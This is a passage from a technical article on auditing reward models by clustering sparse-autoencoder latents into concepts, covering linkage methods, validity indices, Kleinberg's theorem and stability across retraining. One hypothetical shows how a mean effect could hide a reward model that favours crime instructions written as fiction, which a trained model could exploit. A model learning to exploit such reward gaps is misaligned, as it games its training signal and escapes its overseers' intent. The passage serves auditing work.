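The broad concept is misleading because the reward model favors books and articles but penalizes web addresses. Separating out encyclopedias gives the auditor more information about the score, but separating shops from news sites does not. An auditor using only one rank would have missed at least one of these facts or had to read a longer list.

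Ranks are only conventions, however. Defenders of the larger fern classification argued that its genera already contained more species on average than those of flowering plants, but Christenhusz and Chase called such comparisons "fundamentally meaningless". It would be equally risky for an auditor who found 40 middle-rank concepts in one reward model and 30 in another to conclude that the first is more complex.

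### Where the analogy fails

Species have a history of descent whether or not anyone classifies them, so when taxonomists disagree about whether two populations have separated, further evidence of their ancestry may settle the matter. An auditor may call a latent in a small SAE the parent of three latents in a larger one, but developers usually train the two SAEs separately, and neither set of latents comes from the other. Without a history of descent to check, there may be no fact about which division is correct.

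A latent is more like a taxonomist's category than an organism. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) has already sorted the reward model's activations according to its training objective, so an auditor who merges latents is revising an existing classification. An SAE trained on the same reward model with a different dictionary size, sparsity penalty or random seed can produce different categories. The reward model's scores for answers stay the same, so the auditor should check groups of latents against those scores.

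Genetic diseases are a closer comparison in this respect. As McKusick notes, a physician mostly asks whether two syndromes are the same, while a taxonomist builds a branching tree of relationships. The physician can also look for the cause of the signs. But McKusick's test for deafness has no simple equivalent in a reward model. An auditor might ablate one latent, activate another, and check whether the score returns to its previous value. Since the score is a single number, any latent with an effect of the right size would pass, whatever concept it represented.

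Classifying organisms also differs from classifying answers because an organism normally belongs to one species, while an answer can contain a web address, an apology and a numbered list at once. A single latent may even combine two of these, for example by firing only on apologies that contain web addresses. A tree that puts every latent in exactly one group would have no good place for such a latent.

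An auditor's task is easier than a taxonomist's in some ways. Evolution happened once, but an auditor can train ten SAEs and see how often the same division appears. If shops and news sites have separate latents in nine of them, the division is probably not an accident of one training run, although it may still make no difference to the reward model's score. The auditor can also run experiments to get missing evidence. A taxonomist may never find out whether two lizard populations on different islands would interbreed if they met, but an auditor can put a shop link and a news link in the same answer and measure what happens to the score.

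## Merging latents into groups

An auditor who wants a list of concepts rather than latents can build one in five steps: shortlist latents that may affect the score, link pairs that may belong to one concept, cluster the linked latents, inspect each cluster, and ablate its members together to measure their combined effect. Researchers have mostly tried these steps on language models, text embeddings and image models, so an auditor of a reward model has to adapt them.

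### Shortlisting latents

The shortlist of latents to merge has to be much longer than the list the auditor will finally read. In the earlier example, web addresses had a mean effect of 0.072 points, but six latents shared it and none reached the cutoff of 0.03. An auditor who applies that cutoff before merging discards all six before they can be grouped. To catch every concept with a mean effect of 0.03 or more, even if ten latents share the effect equally, the auditor needs a cutoff of 0.003 for individual latents. The auditor can then apply the 0.03 cutoff to the merged groups.

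A generous cutoff also admits latents whose measured effects are mostly noise. This is a minor problem at first, since 3,000 latents form about 4.5 million pairs, which a computer can compare quickly. Some latents that belong in a group will still fall below the cutoff, because latents seldom contribute equally to a shared effect. After clustering, the auditor should therefore look outside the shortlist for close neighbors of each group's members.

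Like a filter on effect size, a filter that keeps only latents firing on the last token can discard parts. An auditor might use one because a reward model usually computes its score at that token. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports tests on language models in which ablation had a non-negligible effect for 548 combinations of a latent and a task. In 213 of them (39%), the latent never fired at the final position. A latent for "https" in the middle of an answer could likewise affect a reward model's score without firing on the last token.

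An auditor should also wait until after the merge to filter latents by meaning, because some may make sense only next to the others in their group. The relevance ratings that Shi and colleagues used as a filter suited their data cleaning, but a fragment such as "slash after .com" would get a low rating for almost any concept an auditor cares about. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu et al., 2024) grouped only latents whose activity a language model could predict well from a description.

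### Evidence for each kind of link

Latents can belong together for different reasons, and each reason calls for its own evidence.

| Possible relationship | Evidence for a link | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of a split | Both fire almost only where the same broader latent fires, and their average effects are similar | Opposite or very different effects |
| Co-firing parts | Both fire on the same answers, and deleting the concept from the text switches both off | One of them stays on after the deletion |
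| Cross-layer copies | Both fire on the same tokens, and the later one stays on without the output of the blocks in between | A joint-effect ratio near 1 |
| A general latent and one that absorbs some of its cases | The specific latent fires on cases of the concept where the general one is silent, and its decoder direction includes part of the general one | Removing that part does not change the specific latent's effect |

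A single similarity score can't cover all four. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, derives a good score for near-duplicates. Li compared SAEs trained from different random seeds on vision encoders, which are networks that turn images into vectors. Let $c$ be the cosine between two latents' decoder directions, $\rho$ their co-activation, and $r$ the second latent's overall strength divided by the first's. The squared difference between what the two latents add to the layer, as a share of the first latent's own contribution, is

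$$1+r^2-2rc\rho .$$

Identical latents score 0, and Li counts a pair as matching if it scores at most 0.25. Two equally strong latents with $c=0.95$ and $\rho=0.9$ score 0.29, so they don't match, although both similarities look high. Li then ablated each latent and its closest match by direction, and compared the changes in the encoder's output. Ablating the closest match had nearly the same effect as ablating the original latent for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the encoder, layer and dictionary size. The formula, which doesn't require running the later layers, predicted the outcome wrongly for at most 1.3% of pairs.

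But the pieces of a split never fire together, so their $\rho$ is 0 and they score at least 1 even if their directions are identical. To find these pieces, the auditor can compare a set of latents with a parent from a smaller SAE. Li tried this kind of search between SAEs of equal size, adding latents one at a time, up to eight, and always choosing the one that brought the total closest to the original latent's contribution. If a parent has split evenly into three children that share its direction, the first child leaves a difference of 2/3, the second reduces it to 1/3, and the third removes it.

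Sometimes the parent is still present in the same SAE. O'Neill and colleagues looked for such "feature families" in SAEs trained on embeddings of astronomy and computer science abstracts. They linked latents by how often one fired when the other did, the same measure as sufficiency and necessity between layers. For example, if a latent for web addresses fires on 6% of answers and a latent for shop links fires on 1%, all of them among that 6%, the general latent covers 100% of the specific latent's cases. Their co-activation is only 0.41 if both are treated as on or off. This measure finds children however rarely they fire, but a latent that fires on nearly every answer will seem to be the parent of every other latent, so the auditor should compare each result with the overlap expected by chance.

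### From links to clusters

The links form a graph, and the simplest way to group the latents is to take its connected components. Two latents then belong to the same group if any path of links connects them. The weakness of this method is chaining, where a series of similar neighbors joins latents that are not similar to each other.

Suppose three decoder directions lie in a plane at 0, 40 and 80 degrees. The cosine between neighbors is $\cos 40^\circ=0.77$, and between the outer two it is $\cos 80^\circ=0.17$. With a threshold of 0.7, the outer two are not linked directly, but both are linked to the middle one, so all three form one component. A fourth direction at 120 degrees would also join, though its cosine with the first is −0.5.

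Average-linkage clustering makes chaining less likely. It starts with every latent in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups $G$ and $H$ with the highest average similarity,

$$s(G,H)=\frac{1}{|G|\,|H|}\sum_{j\in G}\sum_{k\in H}s(j,k),$$

until no average reaches the threshold. In the example, it first joins the middle direction to one of its neighbors. The average similarity of the remaining direction to that pair is $(0.77+0.17)/2=0.47$, so it stays out. Since both neighbors are equally close to the middle direction, only the tie-breaking rule decides which one joins it. An auditor who sees such a near-tie should record that the middle latent could belong to either group.

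However, average linkage gives the wrong result for parents and children. If a parent splits evenly in two, its co-activation with each child is 0.71, but the children's co-activation with each other is 0. Average linkage at 0.7 joins the parent to one child and leaves out the other, whose average similarity to the pair is only 0.35. Connected components correctly join all three. The families O'Neill and colleagues found have this structure. In one astronomy SAE, children fired with their parent about 11 times as often as with each other, though the ratio was only 2.4 in the comparable computer science SAE.

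A reasonable compromise is to group similar directions by average linkage and attach children directly to their parent, without using those children to add more latents to the group. Curved concepts are another exception to average linkage. Latents for the days of the week may form a ring in which only neighbors are similar, so an auditor who wants "names a weekday" as one concept needs to link them through their neighbors.

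The auditor can also remove weak links before clustering. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026), which groups latents by their descriptions, keeps a link only if each latent is among the other's nearest neighbors. A vague latent for punctuation may be among the nearest neighbors of hundreds of others, but it keeps links only to the few that are also among its own nearest neighbors.

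### Inspecting groups and ablating them

A cluster is a proposed merge, and the auditor should test it with evidence that was not used to form it. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) gives an example of a cluster that looked uniform by one kind of evidence (meaning or mechanism) but mixed by the other. Splitting it made both halves more uniform in both meaning and mechanism. An auditor who clustered latents by their descriptions should therefore check their effects, and one who clustered them by co-activation should read the answers on which each latent fires alone.

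Many latents will remain ungrouped. The automated method in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) placed 60.2% of the latents it examined into groups. Those latents came from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. Forcing every latent into a group will add poor matches to the groups.

The last step is to ablate the whole group. Co-firing parts and copies can be tested in a single run, while exclusive pieces have to be tested over many answers. The result needs a baseline because removing any ten latents may change the score. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, built such a baseline for groups of transcoder latents in Gemma-2-2B. They ran each latent on a few prompts that varied a concept, used fixed thresholds to give it a role and a name, and merged latents with the same role and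 name. To test the groups, they suppressed the ones for one US state and amplified the ones for another. The model then named the second state's capital for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states, compared with 0.7% for random sets with the same number of latents at each layer and 4.2% for sets chosen only for their high influence. The method worked less well for the first names of painters, succeeding in 18.9% of cases, compared with 1.1% for random sets.

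An auditor can make the same comparison with the reward model's score. The latents in the random sets should also fire about as often as those in the group, because latents that are mostly off will have little effect whatever they represent.

### Merging latents into topics

Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, group latents whose associated words have similar meanings. They train SAEs on embeddings of whole documents or images and learn a probability distribution over words for each latent. They keep each latent's most likely words, up to 90% of the total probability, and average those words' embeddings to get a vector that represents the latent's meaning. They then use weighted $k$-means to cluster these vectors into a chosen number of topics, giving more weight to latents with a higher average activation. They can change the number of topics without retraining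 the SAE.

The resulting topics were coherent. In a test, a language model saw five words from one topic and one from another, and had to pick the word that didn't belong. Guessing would succeed 17% of the time. Across five text data sets, the model succeeded 54% of the time with 50 topics and 40% with 500, compared with 45% and 32% for the best competing methods. Coarser groups were therefore easier to recognize, at least by their words.

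Weighting latents by average activation can hide rare ones from an auditor. If one member of a topic has 99 times the average activation of another, the rarer one contributes only 1% to the topic's list of words, so a reader would probably miss it. $K$-means also puts every latent into some topic, and the merge doesn't use the reward model's score. Latents for thanking the user and for refusing thanks might have similar words but opposite effects on the score. An auditor could adapt the method by weighting latents by the size of their effects and clustering those that raise the score separately from those that lower it.

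### Learning groups during training

Developers can also train an SAE whose units are already groups, instead of merging latents afterwards. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, designed one for concepts that occupy several dimensions, such as the months of the year. They prove that if a concept varies in three dimensions and only one latent may fire at a time, halving the allowed error at least quadruples the minimum number of latents, up to a constant factor.

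To look for such crowding in existing SAEs, they clustered the decoder directions of one SAE for GPT-2 and another for the larger language model Mistral-7B. They used spectral clustering for GPT-2 and connected components with a cosine threshold of 0.5 for Mistral-7B. For each cluster of more than three latents, they counted the dimensions needed to capture 80% of the variance among its directions. The median cluster had 2.18 latents per dimension in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral-7B. Part of the excess over one latent per dimension comes from the 80% cutoff, since even ten perpendicular directions would give a ratio of 1.25.

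Their subspace-aware SAE (SASA) gives each group $k$ a small block of encoder rows $E_k$ and decoder directions $D_k$. For an activation $a$, it computes a vector $p_k=E_ka$ for every group, keeps the $s$ groups with the longest vectors, and sums their contributions $D_kp_k$. A penalty discourages groups from using more dimensions than necessary. Sparsity applies to whole groups, so splitting a concept within its group has no advantage. The GPT-2 version had 4,096 groups of six directions each, with 20 groups active per token. The table compares it with the best of three other designs, one of them a nested (Matryoshka) SAE.

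| Measure on GPT-2 | Best other SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption, first letters of words | 21.7% | 11.3% |
| Absorption, ten concept families such as weekdays and colors | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Identifying the family member, such as which weekday | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Fidelity of the model's output | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Predicting activity from a description | 88.4% | 83.2% |

SASA's groups had fewer gaps and still distinguished their members, but they were harder to describe. The first-letter results depended on the settings, and with half as many active latents an ordinary SAE did slightly better. The nested SAE had the most absorption here, 37.5% on first letters, although it had much less than ordinary SAEs in earlier studies.

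Training does not guarantee groups of a useful size. One group responded to days, months, years and seasons, which might be too broad for an audit. The entries of $p_k$ can also be positive or negative. With a linear reward head, one group could therefore raise the score for some members of a family and lower it for others, so an auditor would have to measure the effect for each member.

Nested dictionaries also impose structure during training, and *Tree SAE* (2026) aims to learn a hierarchy directly. All these methods require training a new SAE, while merging latents after training works with an existing one and is easier to undo.

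### Effects that cancel and exceptions that disappear

Suppose an auditor merges a latent for safety warnings with a latent for refusals because both fire on answers to dangerous requests. The warning latent raises the score by 0.9 points and the refusal latent lowers it by 0.8. Ablating them together changes the score by only 0.1 points, so the group falls below the cutoff and the auditor misses two large effects.

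Some common ways of clustering can lead to this mistake. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) describes a method for explaining a model that grades essays, a task close to that of a reward model. The method treats strongly correlated features as similar, whether the correlation is positive or negative, and then averages the standardized features in each cluster. The average of two features has a variance of 0.95 if their correlation is +0.9, but only 0.05 if it is −0.9. In the negative case, the cluster's score is nearly constant even though each feature has a variance of 1.

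Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, clustered neurons in the language model Llama 3.1 8B and measured how often neurons in the same group had opposite effects. They compared neurons by two profiles: how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. With three standard methods, 10% to 23% of pairs within groups had opposite effects on every output considered. To prevent this, they set negative similarities to zero and combined the two profiles' similarities with a harmonic mean, which is zero if either similarity is zero. This reduced the share of opposing pairs to 0.1% with 16 groups and 0.0% with 64. A variant that used the same similarities but omitted a normalization step from the clustering had 11.7% opposing pairs with 64 groups.

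In a reward model, the second profile is a single number, so its similarity is always 1 or −1. If the input similarity is $q$, the combined similarity on one answer is $2q/(1+q)$ when the signs match and 0 when they differ. The second profile therefore only checks whether the signs match. An auditor can do the same without *ADAG* by comparing a group's net effect with the sum of its members' absolute effects. For the warning and the refusal together, the net effect is 0.1 and the sum of absolute effects is 1.7. The auditor should also check signs on each answer separately, because a single latent may raise some scores and lower others.

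Opposite signs are a reason to inspect a group, but not always to split it. A latent for encyclopedia links may belong under web addresses even if the reward model favors those links and penalizes other addresses. But the auditor still needs to be able to see the exception, especially if it affects safety. Suppose instructions that help with a crime appear in 5% of answers, and the reward model lowers the score by 2 points for them. In another 0.1% of answers, the instructions are part of a story, and the reward model raises the score by 1 point. The group's mean effect is $-0.100+0.001=-0.099$. An auditor who reads only this number will conclude that the reward model penalizes such instructions, while a language model trained on the reward model's scores could learn to write them as fiction.

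A sign check would catch this case, but it would miss one where the story only reduced the penalty from 2 points to 0.1. The auditor should therefore list each group's most and least favorable members next to its average, and give any member that matters to safety its own entry, even if it rarely fires.

The members should stay visible wherever the group appears, in the way taxonomists list synonyms under a name. The record also needs the reason for each merge, as in this invented entry for "contains a web address":

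| Member | Change in score when it fires | Reason for the merge |
|---|---|---|
| "https", layer 12 | −0.7 | Starting member |
| ".com" or ".org", layer 12 | −0.5 | Fires on the same answers; deleting the address switches both off |
| "https", layer 16 | −0.7 | Copy of the layer-12 latent; adds nothing to the joint effect |
| Encyclopedia links, layer 12 | −0.3 | Absorbs cases of "https"; listed separately because its penalty is smaller |

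The joint effect on an ordinary address is −1.2 points, whereas the first three rows add up to −1.9. If someone later finds that the layer-16 latent fires on answers without an address, they can use the record to see which merge to undo and can keep the other members together.

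## Measuring whether the groups are good

The same latents can form different groups if the auditor changes the similarity threshold or the clustering method. To compare these groupings, an auditor can use a validity index, a number that rates how good a clustering is. Internal indices use only the distances between latents. External indices compare the groups with a labelling from another source. Stability indices compare the groups with those from a second sample of answers or a retrained SAE.

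### Internal indices

Most internal indices favor groups that are compact and far apart. The best known is the silhouette. For latent $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other members of its own group, and $b_i$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The latent's silhouette is

$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,\,b_i)},$$

and the index is the mean over all latents. The value is close to 1 for a latent deep inside its group, 0 for one on the border, and negative for one that is closer to another group. By convention, a latent alone in its group gets 0.

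The distance between two latents is usually 1 minus their cosine similarity. Suppose an auditor has three latents for web addresses and three for thanking the user. Latents from the same set have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so their distance is 0.2. Latents from different sets have a similarity of 0.1, so their distance is 0.9. If each set forms a group, every latent has a silhouette of $(0.9-0.2)/0.9=0.78$, so the mean silhouette for the clustering is also 0.78.

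Now suppose the auditor puts one of the web-address latents in its own group. Its silhouette is 0. The other two web-address latents are as close to it as they are to each other, so their silhouettes are also 0. The thank-you latents still have silhouettes of 0.78, and the mean falls to 0.39.

The silhouette works less well when a concept is split across several latents. For example, latents for links to shops, news sites and encyclopedias may never fire together. If co-activation is measured by cosine similarity, their distance from one another is then 1, the maximum. If they form a group by themselves, their silhouettes can't be above 0, even if the group is correct.

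The Davies–Bouldin index compares each group with the group it is hardest to separate from:

$$\mathrm{DB}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{j\neq i}\frac{\sigma_i+\sigma_j}{m_{ij}} .$$

Here $k$ is the number of groups, $\sigma_i$ is the average distance of group $i$'s members from their centroid (the average of their vectors), and $m_{ij}$ is the distance between two centroids. Lower values are better. The index needs the vectors themselves, not just a table of cosines. If the six latents' cosines come from unit-length decoder directions, the two groups have an index of 0.59. Putting one web-address latent in its own group lowers the index to 0.57, because a group of one has no spread. The silhouette and the Davies–Bouldin index therefore rank the two clusterings in opposite orders. *Are Cluster Validity Measures (In)valid?* (Gagolewski, Bartoszuk and Cena, 2022) instead treats the spread of a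 lone point as infinite, which rules out groups of one.

The gap statistic compares the groups with what the same algorithm finds in random data. Let $W_k$ be the total spread within $k$ groups, where group $g$ has $n_g$ members and $D_{ij}$ is the squared distance between two of them:

$$W_k=\sum_{g=1}^{k}\frac{1}{2n_g}\sum_{i,j\in g}D_{ij},\qquad \mathrm{Gap}(k)=\mathbb{E}^*[\log W_k]-\log W_k .$$

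$\mathbb{E}^*$ is the average over random data sets that have no groups but fill roughly the same space as the real data. Spread shrinks as $k$ grows even in these data sets, so only shrinkage beyond this is evidence of groups. The usual rule is to choose the smallest $k$ whose gap is at least as large as the gap at $k+1$ minus that gap's standard error. Unlike the silhouette and the Davies–Bouldin index, the gap statistic can indicate that there is only one group. It depends on how the auditor draws the random data, and there are several reasonable ways to do this for decoder directions.

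To choose the number of groups, an auditor can compute an index for each candidate number and pick the number with the best value. *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?* (2025) does this for 2 to 20 groups in artificial networks. But the values may differ only slightly. In *Group Communication Analysis* (2018), a study of the roles people take in conversations, the silhouette was 0.33 for two groups, 0.30 for four and 0.31 for six.

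A good value on an internal index doesn't guarantee a sensible clustering. Gagolewski and colleagues searched for the clustering of benchmark data that gave the best value on each of 52 internal indices. Many of these clusterings matched the experts' groups poorly. Some had heavily overlapping groups, and others mainly separated out a few outliers.

Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski (2025), in *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited*, tested 26 internal indices on 16,177 artificial data sets. They argue that an index should rank all the candidate clusterings well, because the algorithm may never produce the best one. In one example, the silhouette and the Dunn index both gave their best score to the true groups, but across all the candidates, the silhouette's correlation with agreement with the true groups was 0.77, while the Dunn index's was only 0.04. They also note that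 real data may have several reasonable clusterings, and that the best one may depend on its purpose.

### Adding the effect on the score

None of these indices depends on the reward model's score. Suppose one of the three web-address latents fires on encyclopedia links and raises the score, while the other two lower it. The distances stay the same, so the silhouette is still 0.78, even though the group contains the kind of exception an auditor most needs to find.

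One remedy is to include the effect in the distance. Let $e_{ij}$ be 0 if two latents move the score in the same direction and 1 if they move it in opposite directions, and let the new distance be

$$d'_{ij}=(1-\alpha)\,d_{ij}+\alpha\,e_{ij},$$

where the auditor chooses the weight $\alpha$. If the thank-you latents all raise the score, the mean silhouettes are as follows.

| Weight $\alpha$ | Web addresses and thanks as two groups | Encyclopedia latent by itself | Encyclopedia latent with the thank-you latents |
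|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

With a weight of 0.2, the original two groups still have the highest silhouette. The best clustering changes at a weight of about 0.41, and at 0.5 it puts the encyclopedia latent with the thank-you latents, because all four raise the score. The auditor would probably want the encyclopedia latent left by itself, but that isn't the best clustering at any weight.

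The data don't determine the right weight. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) combines similarity based on a network's attention weights with similarity based on spatial position in the same way. As the weight on position increased, the silhouette based on position rose and the one based on attention fell. An auditor would face the same tradeoff between concepts and effects. It is simpler to leave effects out of the distance and check the signs within each group after clustering.

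### External indices

An external index needs a reference labelling, such as a list of latents that an auditor has already assigned to known concepts. The Rand index is the share of pairs of latents on which the two clusterings agree, either by putting both latents in one group or by separating them. It is misleading when there are many groups. If 3,000 latents form 300 groups of ten, two unrelated clusterings will agree on about 99.4% of pairs, because both separate nearly all of them. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this:

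$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{\mathrm{RI}-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{RI}]}{\max(\mathrm{RI})-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{RI}]} .$$

$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{RI}]$ is the expected value for random labels with the same number and sizes of groups (*An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods*, 2021). The adjusted index is therefore 1 for perfect agreement and averages 0 for random labels.

The variation of information measures how much a person who knows a latent's group in one clustering still has to learn to find its group in the other. For an auditor's groups $G$ and a reference $R$, it is

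$$\mathrm{VI}(G,R)=H(G\mid R)+H(R\mid G),$$

where $H(G\mid R)$ is the average uncertainty, in bits, about a latent's group in $G$ when its group in $R$ is known. Lower values are better. This index is useful in an audit because its two terms measure different mistakes. $H(G\mid R)$ rises when the auditor divides one concept among several groups, and $H(R\mid G)$ rises when one group mixes several concepts. The table applies both indices to the six latents, with web addresses and thanks as the two reference groups.

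| Auditor's groups | Adjusted Rand index | Splitting, $H(G\mid R)$ | Mixing, $H(R\mid G)$ | Variation of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One web-address latent by itself | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 |
| One web-address latent with the thank-you latents | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| All six latents together | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Six groups of one | 0 | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 |

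The adjusted Rand index is 0 both when all six latents are in one group and when each is in its own group, so an auditor can't use it to tell which way to move the threshold. The two terms of the variation of information do show the direction.

Other external indices are also biased. *Systematic Analysis of Cluster Similarity Indices* (2019) notes that normalized mutual information, a popular alternative, favors smaller groups.

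The main difficulty is getting a reference. *Data-Driven Discovery of Feature Groups in Clinical Time Series* (2025), which groups medical measurements, uses external indices only on artificial data because the true groups are unknown elsewhere. An auditor can build a partial reference by deleting a known concept from some answers and listing the latents that switch off. This gives trustworthy labels for a few concepts but leaves the rest of the clustering unchecked. Both indices also count every latent equally. An auditor who cares more about some latents can weight them by the size of their effect in the variation of information.

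### Kleinberg's theorem

In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg proved that no clustering method can have three properties that each seem reasonable. The theorem covers any method that takes a table of distances and returns a single clustering. The properties are:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying all the distances by the same positive number does not change the groups.
- **Richness:** for every possible clustering, there is some table of distances that produces it.
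- **Consistency:** the groups do not change if distances within them shrink and distances between them grow.

The proof uses a change of scale to turn a coarse clustering into a fine one. Suppose a method with all three properties is clustering latents for shop links, news links and thanks. By richness, some table of distances produces the coarse clustering (all links in one group, thanks in another), and another table produces the fine clustering (shops, news and thanks in separate groups). By consistency, each clustering must stay the same if the distances within its groups shrink and those between them grow. Suppose, then, that each clustering results whenever the distances within its groups are at most 1 and those between them are at least 2.

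If latents of the same kind are 0.01 apart, shop links are 1 away from news links, and all links are 2 away from thanks, the distances meet the condition for the coarse clustering. Doubling them gives 0.02, 2 and 4, which meet the condition for the fine clustering. Changing only the scale has changed the groups, so the method isn't scale-invariant after all. The same argument works for other cutoffs, with different distances and a different multiplier.

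A method can have any two of the properties. For example, an auditor can link the closest latents first and treat each connected component as a group. Stopping the linking at a fixed number of groups violates richness, because the method can't produce any other number. Stopping at a fixed distance violates scale invariance, and stopping at a fixed fraction of the largest distance violates consistency.

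An auditor who links latents above a cosine of 0.7 therefore gives up scale invariance. This matters even though cosines have a fixed scale, because a cutoff that suits one model may not suit another. For example, Leask and colleagues needed a much lower cutoff for Gemma-2-2B than for GPT-2. *Possibility results for graph clustering* (2018) proves a similar impossibility for clustering the nodes of a graph, so working with links instead of distances doesn't avoid the problem.

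The theorem means that no neutral procedure can find the one right granularity from distances alone. The auditor has to supply a number of groups, a cutoff or some other preference, and the audit's questions are a better basis for that choice than a software default.

### Replies to the theorem

In *Measures of Clustering Quality*, Ackerman and Ben-David argue that the contradiction arises because Kleinberg's consistency axiom is too strong. Shrinking the distances within groups and increasing those between them should not make a clustering worse. But it may improve another clustering even more, and the axiom still requires the method to return the original one.

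"Measures of Clustering Quality: A Working Set of Axioms for Clustering" proposes axioms for quality measures, which score a given clustering instead of choosing one. Its consistency axiom requires only that a clustering's score not fall when points in the same cluster move closer together and points in different clusters move farther apart. The paper proves that a measure can satisfy this axiom along with three others: multiplying all distances by the same positive number doesn't change the score (scale invariance), every nontrivial clustering scores highest under some set of distances (richness), and renaming the points doesn't change the score.

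Their proof uses a measure called relative margin. One member of each group serves as its center, and every other point gets a ratio, which is its distance to the nearest center divided by its distance to the second nearest. Relative margin is the lowest average ratio that any choice of centers gives, and lower values are better. For the six latents, it is $0.2/0.9=0.22$ with two groups and 0.48 with one web-address latent split off.

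An auditor can therefore compare clusterings of different granularity without contradiction. However, many measures satisfy the axioms, and they can differ on which clustering is best. Some common measures fail the axioms because they always favor finer or coarser groups. The spread that $k$-means minimizes, for example, is zero when every latent has its own group. Ackerman and Ben-David advise using such measures only to compare clusterings with the same number of groups.

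Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) reply in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* by studying methods that return a hierarchy, in which small groups sit inside larger ones, instead of a single clustering. In the example with links and thanks, a hierarchy can contain the group of all links as well as separate groups for shops and news, so neither level has to disappear when the scale changes. Kuroda and colleagues prove that infinitely many hierarchical methods satisfy versions of all three axioms.

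These methods can produce incompatible hierarchies, but any finite set of them will agree on groups that are far enough from everything else. An auditor can therefore be more confident in a group that appears under several methods. The result also supports listing concepts at several ranks, as taxonomists do, and choosing a rank for each question.

Average linkage does not satisfy the axioms, but a version of single linkage (which joins groups by their closest members) does. This version can join more than two groups at once, whereas standard linkage methods join exactly two and so must break ties arbitrarily. However, single linkage is also the method most prone to chaining, so an auditor may have good reason to keep using average linkage.

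### Comparing real groups with random ones

The gap statistic compares groups with random data, and an auditor can test a whole procedure for finding groups in a similar way. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) clustered the decoder directions of an SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on layer 20 of the language model Gemma-2-9B, and looked for groups whose activity could be described as a mixture of three or more extremes. The extremes of one candidate group seemed to be first-, second- and third-person text.

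A geometric screen selected 13 groups. Levinson then divided the latents at random into groups of the same sizes, and the same screen selected 3 of them. If the random groups are a fair comparison, about 3 of the 13 real groups may have passed by chance.

The next test was whether a group's mixture predicted the model's next token better than the best single latent in the group. Five of the 13 real groups passed, and none of the 3 random groups did. Two other checks would have seemed to support the real groups if there had been no random groups for comparison, but they did not separate the two. In one, Levinson pushed the model's activations toward one of a group's extremes and had another language model judge whether the text changed as expected. The random groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36, which overlaps with the scores of most of the real groups. In the other, text near different extremes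 led to more varied predictions than text near the same extreme, but this was true of every group.

Levinson treats 5 against 0 as the central finding, but three random groups are too few to establish much. If random groups passed as often as real ones did, all three would still fail about 23% of the time. Repeating the random division ten times would probably yield around 30 random groups that pass the screen, which would make the comparison much stronger.

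As with any test of a merge, comparing the groups with random ones requires evidence that wasn't used to form them. An algorithm that groups features by similar direction will produce more compact groups than a random division even if the groups are meaningless. Instead of compactness, the auditor could compare how consistently the features in real and random groups switch off when a concept is deleted from the answers.

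### Stability under resampling and retraining

A stability index is higher when the same groups reappear after something unimportant changes. In the simplest test, the auditor keeps the same SAE and randomly splits the answers in half, computes co-activations and clusters the latents separately on each half, then compares the two groupings with the adjusted Rand index. Repeating this with new splits shows which groups depend on a few unusual answers.

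Retraining the SAE from a different random seed is a harder test. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) recounts Paulo and Belrose's finding that two such SAEs can share as few as 30% of their latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for each latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each, and estimated a latent's probability of reappearing as

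$$\hat p_i=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j\, d_i\cdot d_j^{(k)}\ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

The sum counts how many of the other $N=95$ SAEs have a latent whose decoder similarity to the given latent is at least 0.7. A latent is stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. Training for longer reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

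The type of SAE made a large difference in these results, which compare SAEs with similar numbers of active latents. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each latent, and HierarchicalTopK SAEs train for several values of $K$ at once.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
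| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

TopK is convenient for comparing dictionary sizes, but here it had the fewest stable latents. An auditor who needs groups that reappear might choose an SAE with a sparsity penalty instead, even though its reconstruction is less accurate.

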